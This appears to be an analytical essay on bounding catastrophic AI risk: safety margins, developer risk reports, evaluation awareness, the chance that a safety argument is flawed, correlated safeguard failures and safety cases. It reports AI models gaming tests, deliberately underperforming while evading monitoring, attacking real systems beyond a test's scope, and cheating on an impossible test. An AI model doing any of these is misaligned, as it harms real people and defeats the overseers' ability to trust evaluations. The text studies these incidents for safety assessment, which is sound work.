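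European rules use the term "safety margin" for something similar. Developers can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests did not bring out its full ability, and that people will get around the safeguards.

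The code doesn't set a size for the margin or a method for calculating it. A signatory can meet the requirement by making a reasonable allowance, without having either of the two bounds that a bridge engineer compares to get a margin.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise recommend "adequate margins of safety" for uncertain risk estimates. They note that it is hard to be more exact because estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range of plausible values instead of a clear threshold.

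### Anthropic's risk reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed, among other dangers, whether the company's models could automate research and development. If they could, progress in a field such as AI might become too fast to control. Anthropic rated this risk very low because it considered Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, far from able to do all the necessary work. It also hoped to develop new ways of assessing this ability, since models were nearing the top scores on existing tests.

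METR reviewed this part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about using the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the research itself.

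METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations had since indicated that the model couldn't do the work and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. That lack of reports covered only a few weeks or months, which is a weak basis for ruling anything out. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeats that METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone.

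Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system named Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports because, by August, its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in ability.

A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. It still gives a lower bound on ability, but a model that scores 99% could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Saturation also undermines the inability argument, which depends on the model failing at something easier than the dangerous task. Each time a model passes, the developer has to choose a harder proxy that is closer to the dangerous task.

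Some measures were still changing. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also judged that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This speed-up is a direct measure of what matters, but a company can observe it only after putting the model to work.

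Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. There may be good reasons for the change, but the same model can be over the old threshold and under the new one, so margins measured from the two are not comparable.

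Outsiders struggle to judge how thorough a developer's tests were. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

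### How OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI could therefore no longer make an inability argument for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

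OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but acted as if it might. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

Further tests settled the question within four weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known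 about.

Outside the benchmarks, Astra attacked a well-protected browser and operating system while experts watched. It built an attack that, when someone opened a file, broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. Separately, it combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The case for safety now depended on Astra's training to refuse harmful requests, limits on access, and software that monitors its actions, rather than on what Astra couldn't do.

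The tests worked well here because Astra had the ability being tested, and a working attack is conclusive evidence of that. If Astra had lacked the ability, more tests would have made OpenAI more confident that it did, but none could have been as conclusive.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model's test answers indicate what it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, makes this less certain.

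Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, has become common. In tests described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as intended. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

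A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens evidence about its ability less than evidence about its behaviour. A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Only its failures are in doubt, because it may have failed on purpose. Developers can try to rule this out by reading the model's reasoning, but according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can evade such monitoring when instructed to, even while deliberately underperforming in tests. Training the model on correct answers remains the better check.

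No similar check exists for behaviour. If the grid agent behaves well in a simulated storm, it may behave well in every storm, or only in storms it thinks are simulated. Further training can't settle which is true, because it may only teach the agent to behave well in simulations. If the agent suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, there would be only 40 runs in which it didn't.

The 96% doesn't by itself show that the test results are wrong. A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. And if a model suspected a test just as often in real use, it might behave the same way in both. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each.

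Some evidence suggests that models behave differently in tests than in real use, but the difference doesn't always make them look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

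A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that the model took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this and calls it very tentative. But the line also told the model what the test measured, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the supposed purpose of a test matters most.

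Developers could measure these effects more systematically. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, so nobody can correct the audit's results for it.

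OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

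### Dangers nobody had listed

Tests have one advantage over every bounding argument. They can turn up a danger that nobody had thought of.

In July 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skill by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. But in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

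In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

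In another case, UK AISI accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. Nobody had designed a test for this behaviour, so it came to light only because of the mistake.

In a year of simulated operation, engineers might discover that the grid agent edits maintenance records to make its forecasts come true. A proof about a limiter on generator settings could not have revealed this, because it covers only the routes to harm that its designers included. Engineers could then add a rule against editing the records, and a shield or limiter could enforce it.

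However, tests show what a model can do only if someone examines the results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company found three of them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January and was found only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Axios reports that after such incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

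The incidents have also made thorough testing harder. UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute has since tightened that access. The tighter access protects the public during tests, but evaluators are more likely to underestimate what a model can do if they give it fewer tools than an attacker would.

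## Doubt about the argument itself, and combining several arguments

Engineers may calculate that the grid agent has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a collapse this year, but the figure holds only if their argument is sound. Ord and colleagues worked out how much risk remains when the argument itself might be wrong.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A is either true or false, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, and their probabilities add up:

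P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one, multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". A risk report supplies only P(X | A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at one in 1,000, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed also at one in 1,000. Then

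P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Even an argument that a catastrophe is impossible, as Bethe said of igniting the atmosphere, only sets the first term (the risk if the argument is sound) to zero.

For the grid agent, suppose there is a 5% chance that the engineers' argument is flawed, and a 2% chance of a collapse within the year if it is. These numbers are only illustrative. The annual risk is then

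0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001,

or one in 1,000. If the engineers tighten their bound from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the risk is still one in 1,000. To get it below one in a million without changing the 2%, they would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to less than one in 20,000.

The 2% is the hardest number to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. But engineers can lower it without finding the flaw. For example, a backup controller may prevent a collapse that their argument wrongly ruled out.

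One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but a reported risk of one in a billion could rise far more than it could fall. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take reported figures at face value, the risk in the first example would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

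### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into three kinds. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the laws of gravity. The model applies it to a particular case, such as one asteroid and the planets near its path. The calculation derives a number from the model. If errors of calculation are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct),

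where "adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose.

Calculation errors are common even when people have strong reasons to avoid them. Studies of hospitals imply that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and consider one error per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

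They classify Castle Bravo as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the physics but left out an important reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside it.

Retractions give a rough overall error rate. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Biomedical papers may also be a poor guide to physics or to computer-checked proofs.

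The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One safety analysis for an earlier collider, the RHIC, put the risk below two in a billion a year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument overlooked the selection effect in our own survival.

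This division helps show how much a computer-checked proof would reduce the doubt about the grid agent's safety argument. Suppose the roughly 5% chance of a flaw comes from a 1% chance that the theory is inadequate, a 4% chance that the model is inadequate, and a 0.1% chance of a mistake in the proof. A perfect proof checker would remove only the last of these, reducing the total from 5.1% to 5.0%. Most of the remaining doubt would be about the model, such as whether every command passes through the limiter.

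### What a second argument adds

A second argument can reduce the risk much more than a tighter bound can. Suppose the engineers find another argument that, if sound, would by itself rule out a collapse, and that it also has a 5% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The annual risk then falls from one in 1,000 to 0.0025 × 0.02, or one in 20,000.

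But suppose both arguments assume that nobody ever modifies or steals the model's weights. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data and testing what the model can do both depend on this, since someone with the weights can retrain the model. If the assumption has a 2% chance of being false, about 3.1% is left for each argument's own flaws. Therefore

chance that both fail = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031² ≈ 2.1%.

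| Number of arguments | Annual risk if their flaws are independent | Annual risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 3 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

If the arguments share the assumption, a third argument hardly helps, and adding more cannot bring the risk below 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. Even this figure is probably optimistic, because if somebody has tampered with the weights, the chance of a collapse is likely well above 2%.

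A limiter works regardless of the weights, so it would be a better addition to either argument, though only against harm from the agent's commands.

If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they always coincide. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods of making AI behave as intended. Three of the easiest methods to use are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. They concluded that these three share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model applied what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way. These judgements come from reading the literature, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory.

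In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one AI agent hand its work to another in 18,000 tasks. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either did. With that overlap, two copies that each fail in 10% of tasks would both fail in about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference. A power company may therefore gain very little by asking a second copy of the grid agent to check the first.

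### How a safety case combines arguments

The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, such as "the grid agent will not cause a months-long collapse this year", and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The smaller claims might cover the agent's commands, its advice and intruders who misuse it.

A defeater is a reason one of these steps would fail, such as the operators being able to bypass the limiter. The author records it next to the claim it threatens, then refutes it, changes the system to remove it, or accepts it as a remaining risk and explains why.

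Doubts add up when a claim needs all its parts to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about hacking. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 70 components at the same level, confidence in the whole would be 61%. Several arguments for the same claim can reduce doubt if they don't share their flaws.

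Confidence in a safety case is separate from the risk it claims. If engineers are 95% confident that the annual risk is below one in a million, the remaining 5% goes into Ord and colleagues' formula as the chance that the argument is flawed. A developer can often be more confident in a weaker claim.

### An inability argument under review

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests indicated Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

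Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found counterexamples to the first claim. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. The Knight loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses were well above it.

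The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model had failed these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself, but did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

An overlapping team then tried to use the same safety case as part of a larger one. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work next to people. Team members played the safety experts and the executive who has to decide. The team worried that AI-written documents can look coherent even if nobody understands them, so the executive had to list anything the executive did not understand and say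 whether the decision depended on it.

The team recorded 18 defeaters, 11 of them against the inability branch. One was that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. Another was that both halves of the branch relied on the same kind of test, so they were not independent. The team found "a strong case for removing" the branch and relied instead on physical limits in the robots and on checks of the code. Those checks also have to be independent, because tools that the AI helped write may miss the same faults it does.

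The replacement case is unfinished because nobody has yet gathered the evidence for the new controls. The team changed the decision from whether to use the AI to whether to pay for further work. The trial does not independently confirm the review, because some people took part in both projects.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan object more broadly that many AI safety cases begin only when a model is ready for release, and argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but their safety argument also covers decisions made throughout the design. A safety case written afterwards can become "paper safety", a formality for approving what the company already wanted to do. Starting earlier gives developers more ways to reduce the harm a flawed argument would do, but it does not by itself produce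 an upper bound.

### How much proof is enough

Whether the grid agent is safe enough depends on the standard. With two independent arguments, its annual risk in the example is one in 20,000, which is a tenth of the one in 2,000 assumed earlier for human operators but fifty times a limit of one in a million. Ziosi and colleagues list how to decide which risks are acceptable among the field's open problems.

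The best argument for a numerical limit is that outsiders can check it and compare companies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that the companies' own thresholds for hacking are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm, OpenAI's to what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had none. They propose calculating

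expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success,

with and without the AI, and limiting the difference. If AI doubled 1,000 attempts a year to 2,000 and raised their chance of success from 1% to 2%, at $1 million per success, the expected harm would rise from $10 million to $40 million.

The main difficulty is finding the numbers. Anterola and colleagues describe many of their own inputs for hacking as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any limit. The imagined robotics company aimed for less than a one-in-10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, but its team listed as a defeater the fact that this target had not been derived from anything. A limit also has to apply to the total risk, including the chance of a flaw in the argument. Otherwise, a company could meet it with a precise calculation based on a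 doubtful model.

Comparing an agent with existing systems avoids the need for an absolute number. If society already accepts the risk from human operators, it seems unreasonable to reject an agent that is demonstrably safer. But Lee and colleagues point out that many of the systems used for comparison never had formal certification, so "no worse than baseline" is a weaker argument than it sounds. The baseline can also drift. If each new version may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth replacement can be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

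The third position is about the burden of proof. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the larger a possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could cause its seals to fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

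Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens humanity. The unit matters, because one in ten million per decision would allow the grid agent a risk of about 5% a year.

The main difficulty is that anyone could block anything by naming a large enough disaster. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on experts, and that their probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reason to investigate, but experts disagree widely, and taking a risk seriously does not settle what to do about it. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how this could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The grid agent, by contrast, involves known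 dangers on both sides, because switching it off during an emergency could also cause a collapse.

British safety regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues recommend this rule for AI because multiplying even a tiny probability by an unlimited harm gives an unlimited risk, which would justify forbidding everything. But if the harm is unlimited, no cost of preventing it is grossly disproportionate, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give a catastrophe.
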